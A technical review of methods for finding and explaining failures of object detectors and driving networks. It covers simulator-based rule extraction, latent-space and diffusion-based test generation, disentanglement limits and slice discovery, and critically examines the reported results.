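Kim and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from GTA V, each with one to four cars. They wrote four Scenic programs and drew 950 images from each to learn rules from, plus another 950 to test the rules. They didn't steer the sampling toward failures. Sampling this way finds fewer failures than an active search, but it doesn't distort the failure rates.

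They labelled each image correct or incorrect by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts correct boxes, $FP$ false boxes and $FN$ missed cars, and an image counts as correct if its score exceeds 0.8. Whether an error makes an image a failure therefore depends on how many cars there are. A single extra box lowers the score to 0.67 in an image with one car, which makes it a failure, but a detector that misses one of four cars can still score 0.86. In the fourth scenario, the nearest of four cars swerves into the ego car's lane, and an image in which the detector missed only that car would count as correct.

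Kim and colleagues extracted rules in two ways. A decision tree splits the images on one attribute at a time, for example at a distance of 11 metres, to separate passes from failures as cleanly as possible. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is a rule. The anchors method starts from a single image and looks for a few conditions, all true of that image, under which a model nearly always gives the same output. This requires trying many variations, and rendering them all would take too long, so they trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from the attributes whether the detector would fail, and extracted the anchors from the forest. Because an anchor describes what the forest has learned, new images are needed to test whether it also holds for the detector.

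They also tried both methods with information from inside the detector. They recorded which neurons in one layer were active and looked for the pattern that best matched each label. The match, which they call support, was 0.51 to 0.82 for correct images and 0.18 to 0.28 for incorrect ones. Adding the patterns generally improved the rules for success and worsened the rules for failure, possibly because the failures have several causes and so share no single activation pattern.

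To check a failure rule, Kim and colleagues added it to the Scenic program as extra requirements and generated 500 new images. The table shows the best rule for each scenario.

| Scenario | Best failure rule | Failure rate without the rule | Failure rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Car on a traffic island | x coordinate at most −200.76; distance at most 8.84 m; model "Pranger" | 34.7% | 87.2% |
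| 2. One car partly hides another | After 7:30; any weather except "neutral"; nearer than 11.3 m | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| 3. Three cars merging | Before 8:00; "neutral" weather; first car's heading at most 218.08°; third car's red value at most 95 | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| 4. Car swerving into the lane | Three particular models; three colour ranges | 10.4% | 57.3% |

With 500 images, chance would rarely shift a rate by more than four or five percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain any of the four increases. But the results depended heavily on the choice of method. Two of the 16 failure rules that Kim and colleagues tested gave a lower failure rate than the unrestricted scenario.

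The scenario 1 rule is surprising because people expect a detector to do worse on distant cars. When Fremont and colleagues varied one misclassified image by hand, an approach that a later section describes, they similarly found that closeness to the camera was among the things that hurt their copy of SqueezeDet.

### Strong rules that cover few failures

A rule can raise the failure rate sharply and still explain very little. For a rule $R$, the share of all failures that it covers, its recall, is

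$$P(R \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid R)\; P(R)}{P(\text{fail})}$$

Kim and colleagues looked for the rules with the highest $P(\text{fail} \mid R)$ and used coverage only to break ties. On the 950 test images, their failure rules had very low recall, in some cases zero.

The formula shows how narrow the rules are. If Scenic draws the 14 models equally often, as the paper describes, the Pranger condition alone limits the scenario 1 rule to about a fourteenth of the scenes. Its recall is then at most

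$$\frac{0.872 \times 1/14}{0.347} \approx 0.18$$

and the distance condition lowers it further. At least four fifths of the failures on the traffic island must have some other explanation. For the scenario 3 rule, the same calculation gives a recall of 1% at most.

In scenario 4, three cars must each be a particular model, and two of them must also have colours within set ranges. Under uniform sampling, about one scene in 180,000 meets all these conditions, and the rule covers roughly one failure in 30,000. An anchor starts from a single image, and the other 949 training images almost certainly contained no second example. It is impressive that such a rule still raised the failure rate to 57.3%, but it describes little more than the surroundings of one failing scene. (The paper also gives its failure rules a "feature space coverage" of 69% to 96%, but this can't be the share of scenes that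 meet them.)

The rule for Scenario 2 is much broader because its time and weather conditions exclude only about a fifth of the scenes. More than half of the images that meet the rule are passes.

Rules for success did better on both counts. In scenario 1, the detector was right on 89.4% of the test images in which the other car was more than about 11 metres away, compared with 65.3% overall. In each scenario, the better of the two decision trees predicted success with an F1 score between 0.63 and 0.78. These rules are more useful for finding where the detector can be trusted than for explaining why it fails.

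### When the cause is not on the list

The success rule for scenario 1 requires an x coordinate of at least −198.1 on the game's map and doesn't mention distance. The camera stood at −209.1, so the condition amounted to a distance of more than 11 metres. With the camera anywhere else on the map, the same rule would mean something different or nothing at all. Kim and colleagues could translate it into a distance because they knew where the camera was and had thought to add distance, which the game doesn't record, to the attributes.

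Time of day may be a similar proxy. Kim and colleagues chose the location for scenario 3 so that the rising sun would shine into the camera, and the failure rule includes "before 8:00". The likely cause is glare, which depends on the height of the sun and the direction of the camera, neither of which was listed directly. The same hour might not cause failures on a road that runs the other way.

In scenario 2, the failure rule and the best success rule both require a time after 7:30 and any weather except "neutral", so these conditions can't distinguish passes from failures. Both rules came from decision trees, and the shared conditions probably just mark the branch that the tree then split by distance. Someone who saw only the failure rule could easily conclude that the weather caused the failures.

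Kim and colleagues suspect that pedestrians also contributed to the weak result in scenario 2. GTA V added them close to the camera, although the program contained none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The game offers no way to remove these pedestrians or record where they are. Even if the detector finds both cars, one extra box around a pedestrian lowers the F1 score to exactly 0.8, which counts as a failure.

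Suppose such pedestrians appear in 20% of the images, regardless of the listed attributes, and always cause a failure. Then the images matching any rule will have a failure rate of at least 20%, and no success rule can be right more than 80% of the time. More images won't help, because the data has no column for the attribute that would explain the failures. An unlisted cause that correlates with a listed attribute is worse, since the algorithm will find a convincing rule that names the wrong cause.

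Even an attribute on the list can be too coarse. "Pranger" is a park ranger's vehicle in the game, and the name covers its size, shape and markings at once. Because real roads have no Prangers, an engineer using the rule would have to find out which of these properties causes the detector's errors and then look for real vehicles that share it.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces an image of 1920 by 1200 pixels to a few attributes, and that a poor choice of attributes may leave no pattern to find. They also fixed the camera's position and direction in every scenario, which removed most of the variation in background. Their rules come from a video game and may not hold for real photographs.

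### Mapping failures across named features

A search for the worst failures may return many versions of one problem. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) instead looks for failures across a whole grid. The engineer picks two features, such as the number of turns in a road and the sharpness of its tightest bend, and divides the range of each into up to 25 steps, so that each cell of the grid stands for one combination of values.

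The algorithm starts with a varied set of roads, tests each one and places it in its cell. It then picks a filled cell at random, slightly changes the road in it, tests the new road and finds its cell. If that cell is empty, or if the new road comes closer to causing a failure than the one already there, the algorithm stores the new road in the cell. It repeats this until time runs out. Because it doesn't favor cells whose roads come close to causing a failure, it keeps exploring parts of the grid where the system does well.

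Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a network that steers a simulated car from camera images, and counted it as a failure when the car left its lane. Because the network combines perception and control, the results are not direct evidence about how well networks draw boxes around objects.

Choosing the features took a lot of human work. Four people independently described 40 random roads, agreed on a vocabulary and then rated 400 more. For each feature, the researchers looked for a formula that matched the ratings. The best formulas for smoothness, complexity and range of directions had correlations of 0.58 to 0.66 with the ratings. In a parallel study of handwritten digits, the raters often disagreed about how smooth a digit was, and the best formula had a correlation of only 0.05. A search can't use a feature that nobody can measure, even if the feature has a clear name, so the researchers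 dropped smoothness from the digit study.

DeepHyperion found an average of 140 to 213 failures in ten hours of simulation, depending on the pair of features. DeepJanus, an earlier tool that looks for pairs of similar roads with different outcomes, found about 5. To see whether a cell predicts failure, Zohdinasab and colleagues divided the number of failures in it by the number of roads the search had created there. They highlighted cells with a failure rate above 0.8 and a confidence interval entirely above 0.65. At 95% confidence, a cell needs at least eight roads to qualify, even if they all fail.

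No cell qualified when both features described the road (the number of turns and the tightest bend). Clear regions of failure appeared only when at least one feature described how the car drove, such as its average position in the lane or how much its steering varied. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that such behavioural features may be more useful for characterising failures. But they define failure as leaving the lane, and a car that drives close to the edge is already close to doing that. Although the pattern is real and easy to state, it mostly redescribes the outcome, and an engineer can't use it to identify dangerous roads in advance.

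The rates in the cells may also be misleading. The search creates new roads by altering the worst ones it has found, so the roads in a cell are not a representative sample of all roads with those features. Generating new roads for a highlighted cell, as Kim and colleagues did with their 500 images, would show how closely the rate matches that of a fresh sample.

*Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes several successors. DeepHyperion-CS preferentially alters inputs that have already led to new discoveries. It found failures in more cells than the original for five of six pairs of features, but on the driving task its maps looked almost the same as the original's. With DeepAtash, the engineer chooses a cell, such as one whose inputs are common on the road but rare in the training data, and the algorithm searches for varied failures in or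 near it.

For driving, that search wastes many slow simulations on roads far from the target. DeepAtash-LR therefore first runs full simulations and uses the results to train a fast model, such as a linear regression, that predicts how the car will drive. After that, it simulates only the roads that the model predicts will be close to the target. Zohdinasab found this model indispensable for producing failures in the chosen cells.

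DeepTheia does not need the human experts. It takes its features from what a neural network has learned about the images and uses diffusion models, a kind of image generator, to alter the images. Zohdinasab tested it on handwritten digits and photographs of ordinary objects, not on driving. People judged that the images in a cell belonged together, but this does not show that they could say what the images had in common.

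She also asked software engineering experts to assess explanations of failures in two classification tasks. Some explanations highlighted parts of the input, as heatmaps do, and others used feature maps. In 28% of cases, the experts found none of the explanations useful. Evidently, naming the features makes an explanation readable but doesn't ensure that it is useful.

### Newer rules, mostly about driving

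Kim and colleagues learned from random images, few of which lay close to the border between passing and failing. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) describes SEDE, a method that searches for that border. It starts with a group of similar failures of a vision network and uses an evolutionary search to generate more of them in a simulator. For each unsafe image, it generates a safe one that is as similar as possible. A learning algorithm then extracts ranges of simulator settings that separate the unsafe images from the safe ones. The pairs make the rule less likely to include an irrelevant setting, since both images in a pair will have nearly the same value for it, but they can't reveal a cause that the simulator has no setting for.

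Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly applied such ideas to how a car drives. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) searches for situations where two versions of a driving system behave differently. It extracts rules with RuleFit, a method that takes candidate rules from many decision trees and weights them by how well they predict. In one example, the updated version does moderately better when vehicles to the left keep a fairly steady speed and static obstacles lie ahead or to the right. The researchers translated the ten most important rules into plain sentences and asked experts how easy each was to understand and whether it helped them decide what to test next. The answers can show whether people find the rules useful, but not whether the rules are true.

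*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* trained a random forest on time to collision, distance and relative speed to predict which encounters with other vehicles would lead to a failure once the search altered them. The trade-off was the reverse of the one in Kim and colleagues' rules. Recall was between 0.64 and 0.86 in all but one scenario, so the forest caught most of the failures. Precision was only 0.12 to 0.41, so most of its warnings were false. The three quantities were therefore enough to locate failures roughly, but not to identify which encounters fail.

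*Dynasto* (2026) describes failures by events instead of fixed values. It removes near-duplicates from the failures a search has found, turns each remaining failure into a sequence of named events, such as another car cutting in from the side, and groups similar sequences. This suits failures where the order of events matters, because a single row of attributes can't capture that order. The method describes how vehicles interact, not what a detector saw.

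*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports experiments in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and two drives with a real car, at 10 and 25 miles per hour, in which a person partly blocked the view. Detection depended heavily on distance and other variables that describe the situation. At 25 miles per hour, it failed badly enough to put the car in an unsafe condition. The paper presents the drives as confirming its simulations. Two drives can show that similar failures occur outside the simulator, but not that the simulator correctly predicts the conditions in which they occur or their rates.

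Language models can describe a failure without being limited to a fixed list of attributes. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) gives a model the record of a failed simulation, including the map, the other road users, the weather and puddles. The model writes a structured explanation that lists the likely causal interactions, its uncertainty and the conditions that new test scenes should preserve. Fixed rules and the simulator then check the scenes built from this explanation. The method tests complete driving systems, and the model still receives only what the simulator recorded, so it would have missed the pedestrians in GTA V too. If the car crashes again in a new scene, the preserved conditions were enough to reproduce the crash in that setting, but finding out which of them were necessary requires removing them one at a time.

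## Searching learned image representations and generative models

Engineers can search for failures without a fixed list of scene attributes by training a generative model on photographs. The model learns dimensions along which the photographs vary, and the engineers search those dimensions for failures. Unlike a pixel search, this gives every failure a position in a space that all the photographs share, though a person still has to name the dimensions.

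### Turning a traffic light into 32 numbers

VATLD, the Bosch system, works on traffic lights cut out of street scenes. Gou and colleagues took 10,683 of them from the training photographs of a public Bosch dataset, scaled each crop to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a variational autoencoder on them. This is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a crop $o$ into a code $z$ of 32 numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture $\tilde{o}$. Training minimises

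$$\mathcal{L} = \|o-\tilde{o}\|^2 + \gamma\,|D_{KL}-C| + \mu\, CE(y,\tilde{y}) + \nu \sum_l \|\phi^l(o)-\phi^l(\tilde{o})\|^2$$

The first term measures pixel error. In the second, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the distribution of codes is from independent bell curves. Holding it near a target $C$ limits how much information the encoder can put in the code, which is meant to make each number control a single property. The other two terms use a separate network trained to recognise a light's colour. They penalise a rebuilt picture if that network gets the colour $\tilde{y}$ wrong, or if the network's inner layers $\phi^l$ respond to it differently than to the original.

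Colour labels therefore played a part in the training, although the paper remarks that "we didn't explicitly use color attributes".

### Finding the failure from outside the detector

The search needs only the detector's outputs. It encodes a light, makes 512 randomly shifted copies of the code, decodes them, pastes each resulting light back into the street scene and records the detector's confidence. Averaging the shifts, weighted by the scores, gives an estimate of the gradient:

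$$\nabla = \frac{1}{K\delta}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k\,\hat{f}_k$$

Here $K$ is 512, $\sigma_k$ is a random direction, $\delta$ sets the size of the shifts and $\hat{f}_k$ is the score after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The search then moves the code in small steps against the gradient and tests the decoded light after each step, until the confidence falls below 0.5. If that hasn't happened after 500 steps, the search stops. No number in the code may move more than two standard deviations from its starting value.

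The short code makes this practical. If the score responds roughly linearly to the code, the random error in the estimated direction has a length of about $\sqrt{d/K}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, while the true signal has a length of at most 1. With 32 dimensions, the error is about 0.25. With the 12,288 values of a 64 by 64 colour crop, it would be about 4.9, so the estimate would be mostly noise.

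The detector initially found 7,286 of the lights, and the search made it miss 6,830 of them, or 93.7%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 6,803, probably because someone swapped two digits.)

This success rate is less impressive because the search budget is generous. If the codes follow independent bell curves, as the training encourages, two unrelated lights typically lie $\sqrt{2 \times 32} = 8$ standard deviations apart. The budget lets a code move by two standard deviations in all 32 dimensions, a total distance of $2\sqrt{32} \approx 11.3$, so a light can move farther than the typical distance to an unrelated one. Many searches presumably stop much earlier, but Gou and colleagues don't count how many of the altered crops a person would still call a traffic light.

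The algorithm checks that the detector finds the original crop, but it also needs a control to check that the detector still finds the decoder's copy of that crop. Autoencoders tend to blur fine detail. If the blur alone hides a small light, the algorithm records a success after its first tiny step, even though moving the code did not cause the failure.

### How analysts read darkness and colour ambiguity

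VATLD arranges the lights on a map so that similar ones lie close together. Its axes are the two combinations of the 32 numbers along which the lights differ most. The experts read the horizontal axis as colour, from green to red, and the vertical axis as brightness. Each tile can show a sample light, the detector's confidence or a robustness score, which is the average share of its budget that the search used.

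Robustness was very low in the middle of the bottom edge. The experts selected that area, and the system ranked the 32 dimensions by how well each separated the selected lights from the rest. Dimensions 7 and 4 ranked highest. After looking at sample images along each dimension, the experts interpreted the selected range of dimension 7 as ambiguous colour and that of dimension 4 as darkness. Arrows showing the direction of attack on dimension 7 pointed toward the ambiguous middle. The experts concluded that the detector is fragile when a light is dark and its colour is unclear.

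The ranking supports the pattern less than it seems to, because the experts had selected lights from the middle of a colour axis and the bottom of a brightness axis. A ranking of what distinguishes those lights was bound to return something like colour and brightness. The evidence for the pattern is the map, which shows that the detector also had low confidence in unaltered training photographs from the same area. Gou and colleagues present this evidence as coloured tiles and don't compare the failure rate for dark, ambiguous lights with the rate for other lights.

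The names also depend on which part of a dimension a person looks at. When the experts later chose ranges from which to generate training data, they used dimension 7 in three ways:

| Range of dimension 7 | Combined with | Experts' reading |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1.2 | Dimension 13 from −3 to −1.8 | Very bright red lights |
| −0.75 to 0 | Dimension 28 from −3 to −1.75 | Yellow lights |
| −1 to 1 | Dimension 4 from 1 to 4 | Dark lights of ambiguous colour |

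A light with a value of −0.5 on dimension 7 could be yellow or of no clear colour, depending on its values on the other dimensions. The name "colour ambiguity" therefore fits only part of dimension 7's range, and only when the other dimensions have certain values. A different analyst with different sample images might have chosen another name. Training on the generated lights improved the detector, which shows that the lights were useful but doesn't confirm that the name was right.

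The code also leaves out everything beyond the crop. The experts went back to the full scenes to find out why the fragile lights were dark, and found that they were far away, shaded by trees and buildings, or partly hidden. An engineer can act on "in the shade of a tree" more easily than on "dark", but no search of these 32 numbers could return it. Scaling every crop to the same size also removes distance, except as blur. Gou and colleagues justify the crops by saying that most detectors rely on local features, and they leave scene context to future work.

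### Why photographs alone can't fix the dimensions

Failures would be easier to explain if an autoencoder gave each property its own dimension, a goal known as disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

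A small example shows why. Suppose the images vary in only two ways, darkness $a$ and colour ambiguity $b$, and that these follow independent bell curves of the same width. Now define

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These two numbers also follow independent bell curves of that width. A decoder that takes $u$ and $v$ can produce the same pictures with the same frequencies as one that takes $a$ and $b$. But changing $u$ makes a light both darker and more ambiguous. The photographs look the same either way, so the training procedure can't determine from them which pair to learn. The theorem shows that for any set of independent factors with a probability density, not just bell curves, there are infinitely many alternative codes in which every number mixes all the factors.

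The search still works despite this problem, since it needs only a decoder that makes plausible lights, but VATLD's robustness score becomes unreliable. If the detector fails on a light once the light is two standard deviations darker, the code moves by 2 when darkness has its own dimension. In the mixed code, the same change moves $u$ and $v$ by 1.41 each, for a total of 2.83. The score would therefore rate the detector 41% more robust on the same light, with the same altered picture.

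Locatello and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder can still find the right dimensions in practice, through luck or good design. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. One of the six was the variant on which Gou and colleagues based their method. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed used to start training. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. When they took the best settings for one dataset and score and used them with a different dataset and score, both picked at random, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 54.9% of the time.

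An engineer who retrains VATLD's autoencoder may therefore find that darkness is spread over several dimensions or shares one with another property. The colour labels help only a little, because they train the decoder to preserve colour without requiring that it be stored in a single dimension.

Later work has not overturned the theorem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) restates it for practitioners. The longer *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the scores don't always agree on which models are disentangled. Extra information can get around the problem. The original paper suggests using groups of images known to share a factor, the order of frames in a video, or a learner that can act on the scene and see what changes. It notes that mathematicians had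 already shown, for a related problem, that order in time can be enough to recover the factors. Driving data has plenty of ordered frames, with successive ones showing the same light from different distances.

Another option is a generator whose design happens to separate properties well. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) prefers StyleGAN, an image generator that first converts a random code into a second code, because the second code tends to separate visual features. It describes the codes of diffusion models as still entangled. The theorem allows some generators to separate properties well, but testers have to check each model by varying one number in its code and seeing whether labelled properties other than the intended one also change.

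### Repainting the scene around a car

A diffusion model makes far more detailed pictures than an autoencoder like VATLD's. It learns to remove increasing amounts of random noise from photographs. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. An inpainting version fills in only a chosen part of an existing picture.

Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, used inpainting to leave the object alone and change everything around it. A segmentation network finds the outline of a car. The inpainting model, a version of Stable Diffusion, replaces the rest of the picture according to a prompt that asks for fog, snow, glare or another condition. Meanwhile the pipeline adjusts the noise $\epsilon$ to increase the detector's error:

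$$\epsilon_{\text{optimised}} = \epsilon + \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{od}}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \epsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{od}$ is the detector's loss for classes and box positions, $z_t$ is the partly denoised image in the generative model's latent space, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Unlike VATLD's search, this one needs access to the detector's internals.

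Leaving the car's pixels unchanged almost certainly keeps the label "car" correct, but it also keeps the car's original lighting. If a white car photographed by day is placed in a generated night scene, the result is an image no camera would record, and the detector may fail because of the mismatch in lighting rather than because of the night.

Only 6.58% of the generated images caused a failure. Zarei and colleagues don't give the count behind this percentage, but it matches 5 of the 76 images for which they report similarity scores. If those were the images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 15%. The figure isn't comparable with VATLD's 93.7%, because VATLD could change the object itself. It would be more useful to compare it with the failure rate for the same prompts and ordinary, unoptimised noise. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the failures were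 due to the search or the fog.

Zarei and colleagues also altered some of the failing images. The failure persisted when they changed the car from white to red or blue and when they changed the season to winter, which suggests that neither the original colour nor the original season was necessary for the failure in those examples. It also persisted in videos generated from a failing image, but this is weaker evidence because the video generator uses the failing image as its first frame and is designed to keep the rest of the video consistent with it.

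### Captions that find failures everywhere

To explain the failures, the pipeline overlays a Grad-CAM heatmap on each image and asks GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, what might have misled the detector. The prompt has separate questions about misclassified objects, missed objects and detections of objects that aren't there, and it includes an instruction to skip any question for which the model finds no evidence. GPT-4o doesn't receive the detector's output.

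The researchers scored the captions by hand. On car images with failures, the captions mentioned 75% of the actual errors. On car images without any failure, they falsely reported an error in 83% of the possible cases. The captions were thus slightly more likely to report an error when there was none, which makes them almost useless for telling whether the detector made one.

The paper also reports that 99% of the car captions accurately described the picture and its heatmap. Such captions can still raise false alarms, because a caption can correctly describe the heatmap as bright over the road but wrongly conclude that the detector missed the car. Among the failing car images whose errors the captions identified, the researchers judged the evidence accurate in 97%. They based this on whether the explanation matched the heatmap, and did not change the supposed cause to see whether the detector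 recovered.

Zarei and colleagues found more concrete patterns by looking at the images themselves. Failing images often had low contrast, an obstructed view or autumn foliage, while successful ones tended to have high contrast and bright green foliage. When the detector missed the car, the heatmap most often highlighted the road. This may be a result of the miss rather than its cause, because a detector that doesn't respond to a car will show less activity there. The detector also tended to classify a car as a truck when part of the road was visible behind its roof. This pattern is specific enough to test, since an engineer could repaint just that strip of road and run the detector again. Zarei and colleagues propose using such edits to test causes in future work.

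### Steering the whole generator

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, steer a diffusion model more forcefully. Their method, HyNeA, copies parts of the generator into a second network, attaches this network to the original and trains it separately for each test image. HyNeA generates a street scene and checks that the detector finds the intended object. It then runs the detector on the finished image, calculates how every generation step affected the output, and adjusts the second network until the detector gives the wrong class.

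Weissl and colleagues tested it on YOLOv8 with a generator trained on road scenes and made ten images for each of five kinds of object. They compared it with GIFTbench, which recombines and mutates the generator's codes without using gradients.

| | HyNeA | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top-five detections whose class changed | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Detector runs per image | 5.7 | 232 |
| Seconds per image | 113 | 175 |
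| Structural similarity to the starting image (1 = identical) | 0.74 | 0.61 |

HyNeA is the better tool for producing failures, but it doesn't explain them. Each run starts from its own image and finds its own change, just as a pixel search does. It also penalises the total difference in pixel values between the original and altered images, as a pixel search does. A generator guided by gradients could satisfy that objective with the same faint patterns that fool detectors in ordinary pixel attacks, which people can't name. Testing the images on a retrained copy of YOLOv8, as Crawford and colleagues did with classifiers, would show how many of the failures are specific to one copy of the network. Weissl and colleagues report no such test for the driving images, and their human raters judged only pictures of animals, teddy bears and pizza.

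### Naming the change before making it

Image editors that follow written instructions avoid the problem of naming dimensions, because each change is described in words before it is made. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a driving rule and a tree of features that shouldn't affect it. Under one rule, the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is close ahead in the same lane, regardless of that vehicle's colour or type.

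The system takes 100 images on which the network satisfies the rule and uses a diffusion-based editor to change one feature, ten times per image. A second model compares each failing image with its original and describes the differences. The system groups similar descriptions, then generates new images for the most common ones and measures how often the network fails on them, to avoid mistaking a common edit for a cause of failure.

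The network in the main experiment takes images from the CARLA simulator and outputs steering and acceleration. When the editor turned the vehicle ahead green, the network broke the rule in 39.7% of the images. The rate was 11.3% when the editor turned the vehicle blue and 10.5% when it changed the vehicle to a truck. The comparison between colours is the most convincing evidence in any of these studies, because if the editing itself confused the network, repainting a car blue should make it break the rule about as often as repainting it green. The system also identified teal, which nobody had put in the tree.

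The results for backgrounds are harder to interpret. When the editor could change the whole background, the network failed 64% of the time on a rule requiring it to accelerate at a green light, and 90% and 86% of the time on two rules against steering left. It never failed on the rule against accelerating toward a vehicle ahead. A network that slowed down and drifted left whenever a picture looked unfamiliar would produce the same results, whatever the background showed. Having the editor redraw the scene without changing its contents would help rule this out.

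Edits that stopped the rule from applying can explain only some of these failures. Automatic checks found that, on average, 93.4% of the edited images still met the rule's conditions. For background edits under the green-light rule, the figure was 84.3%, so at most about a quarter of the failures there could come from scenes that no longer required accelerating. Mozumder and colleagues looked at some of the rejected images and thought that most of the errors came from the checks rather than the edits.

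They also conclude that combined changes amplify the network's weakness. For one of the steering rules, changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of images, changing a traffic-light pole in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%. But two unrelated causes with those rates would already produce a combined rate of

$$1 - (1-0.291)(1-0.267) \approx 0.48$$

so there is little left for an interaction to explain. For vehicles the combination went the other way. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5% of images, well below the 39.7% for green vehicles in general.

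Another benchmark, *ReactBench-AD* (2026), shows how to check whether an edit caused a failure. It inserts pedestrians and cars into the path of driving models, which often fail to react to them. The inserted objects aren't fully photorealistic, so the models might be processing them as artefacts. However, an ordinary detector found the objects in 99.3% of the images in which they were visible, and models that work from single frames also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles. The detector's success doesn't prove that the driving models perceived the objects, but the two results together make the quality of the editing an unlikely explanation. In tests of a detector, a second, independently trained detector could provide a similar check.

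Image editors can also start from a failure and search for the smallest change that removes it. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes two such methods for driving scenes. STEEX changes the style of a scene but keeps its layout, while OCTET can also move objects. A change that makes the network succeed comes closer to an explanation than a heatmap does, provided the generator made only the changes that are visible.

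### What the generator leaves out

The advantage of these methods over a pixel search is that they produce images a person can look at and discuss. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that searching a generator's latent code typically keeps tests closer to the training data than altering pixels does. It also says that the correct label can become uncertain near the border between two classes, which is where a search for failures tends to go. For example, an image of a traffic light halfway between red and green may be a hard case for the detector, or it may have no correct label.

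The generator also limits what the search can find, and these limits aren't written down. An engineer can read a Scenic program and see that snow is missing from the list. VATLD's autoencoder learned from about ten thousand lights in one dataset, and if few or none of them were covered in snow, its decoder can't generate one that is. The search will then report no failures in snow, just as it would if the detector handled snow perfectly. Gou and colleagues describe their generated lights as outside the distribution of the training data, but the decoder can only recombine what it learned from that data.

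How often a failure appears in the output does not indicate how often it occurs on the road. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a diffusion model that generated simulated sensor errors rather than images, trained on collisions at a junction with traffic from four directions. Collisions with cars from the north were far more frequent and dominated the training data, so the model missed types of failure involving cars from the other three directions. Training a separate model for each direction fixed this, but it was possible only because the researchers already knew that the failures differed by direction.

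## Finding a shared pattern in a batch of failures and testing whether it is the cause

Slice discovery is the usual way to find what a batch of failures has in common. A slice is a subset of the test data whose members share some attributes, and a slice discovery algorithm looks for slices on which the model does unusually badly. Unlike rule extraction from simulator attributes, slice discovery also works on ordinary photographs with no record of the scene.

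### From a group of photographs to a claim someone can check

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that runs slice discovery on dash-cam photographs. The algorithm returns only groups of photographs, but the company needs a description such as "the model fails to identify stop signs in snowy environments". If that description is wrong, collecting more snowy photographs wastes effort and may even make the model worse on other images.

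Producing and testing such a sentence takes four steps. First, the method describes every image, or every object in it, using either a set of attributes in words or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar images get similar lists. Second, it looks for subsets with a high error rate. Third, a person or a language model puts into words what the members of a subset have in common. Fourth, the engineer collects other images that fit those words and measures whether the model does worse on them.

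For this last step, Johnson and colleagues define the performance gap

$$\text{Gap}(\Phi) = \text{accuracy on } D - \text{accuracy on } \Phi$$

where $D$ contains all images of the object and $\Phi$ contains all those that fit the description. The description counts as correct if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, for example 0.2. The set $\Phi$ has to include images from outside the slice, because any algorithm can build a slice with a 100% error rate by collecting failures.

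### Grouping failures by similarity

*HUDD* (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), one of the earlier methods, groups failing images by their heatmaps. It first appeared in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). For each failing image, it works backwards from the network's output and scores every neuron's contribution. The scores in one layer form a heatmap. A clustering algorithm starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. HUDD does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and names the cause. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) explains that without clustering, an engineer using heatmaps would have to inspect every failing image, which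 is rarely feasible.

The method assumes that images a network gets wrong for the same reason produce similar heatmaps. According to *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, its clusters have helped engineers find gaps in the training set, incomplete definitions of the classes and limits in the simulator's controls. Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022), in *HUDD*, claim that it identified all the distinct root causes of errors in the automotive networks they tested. Nobody has a complete list of the causes of a trained network's errors, so "all" can only mean the causes the researchers could recognise.

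The 2020 paper has more concrete evidence. On simulator images, failures in the same cluster had similar values for some simulation parameters. But HUDD clusters only the failures, so it can't show whether images that passed have the same values.

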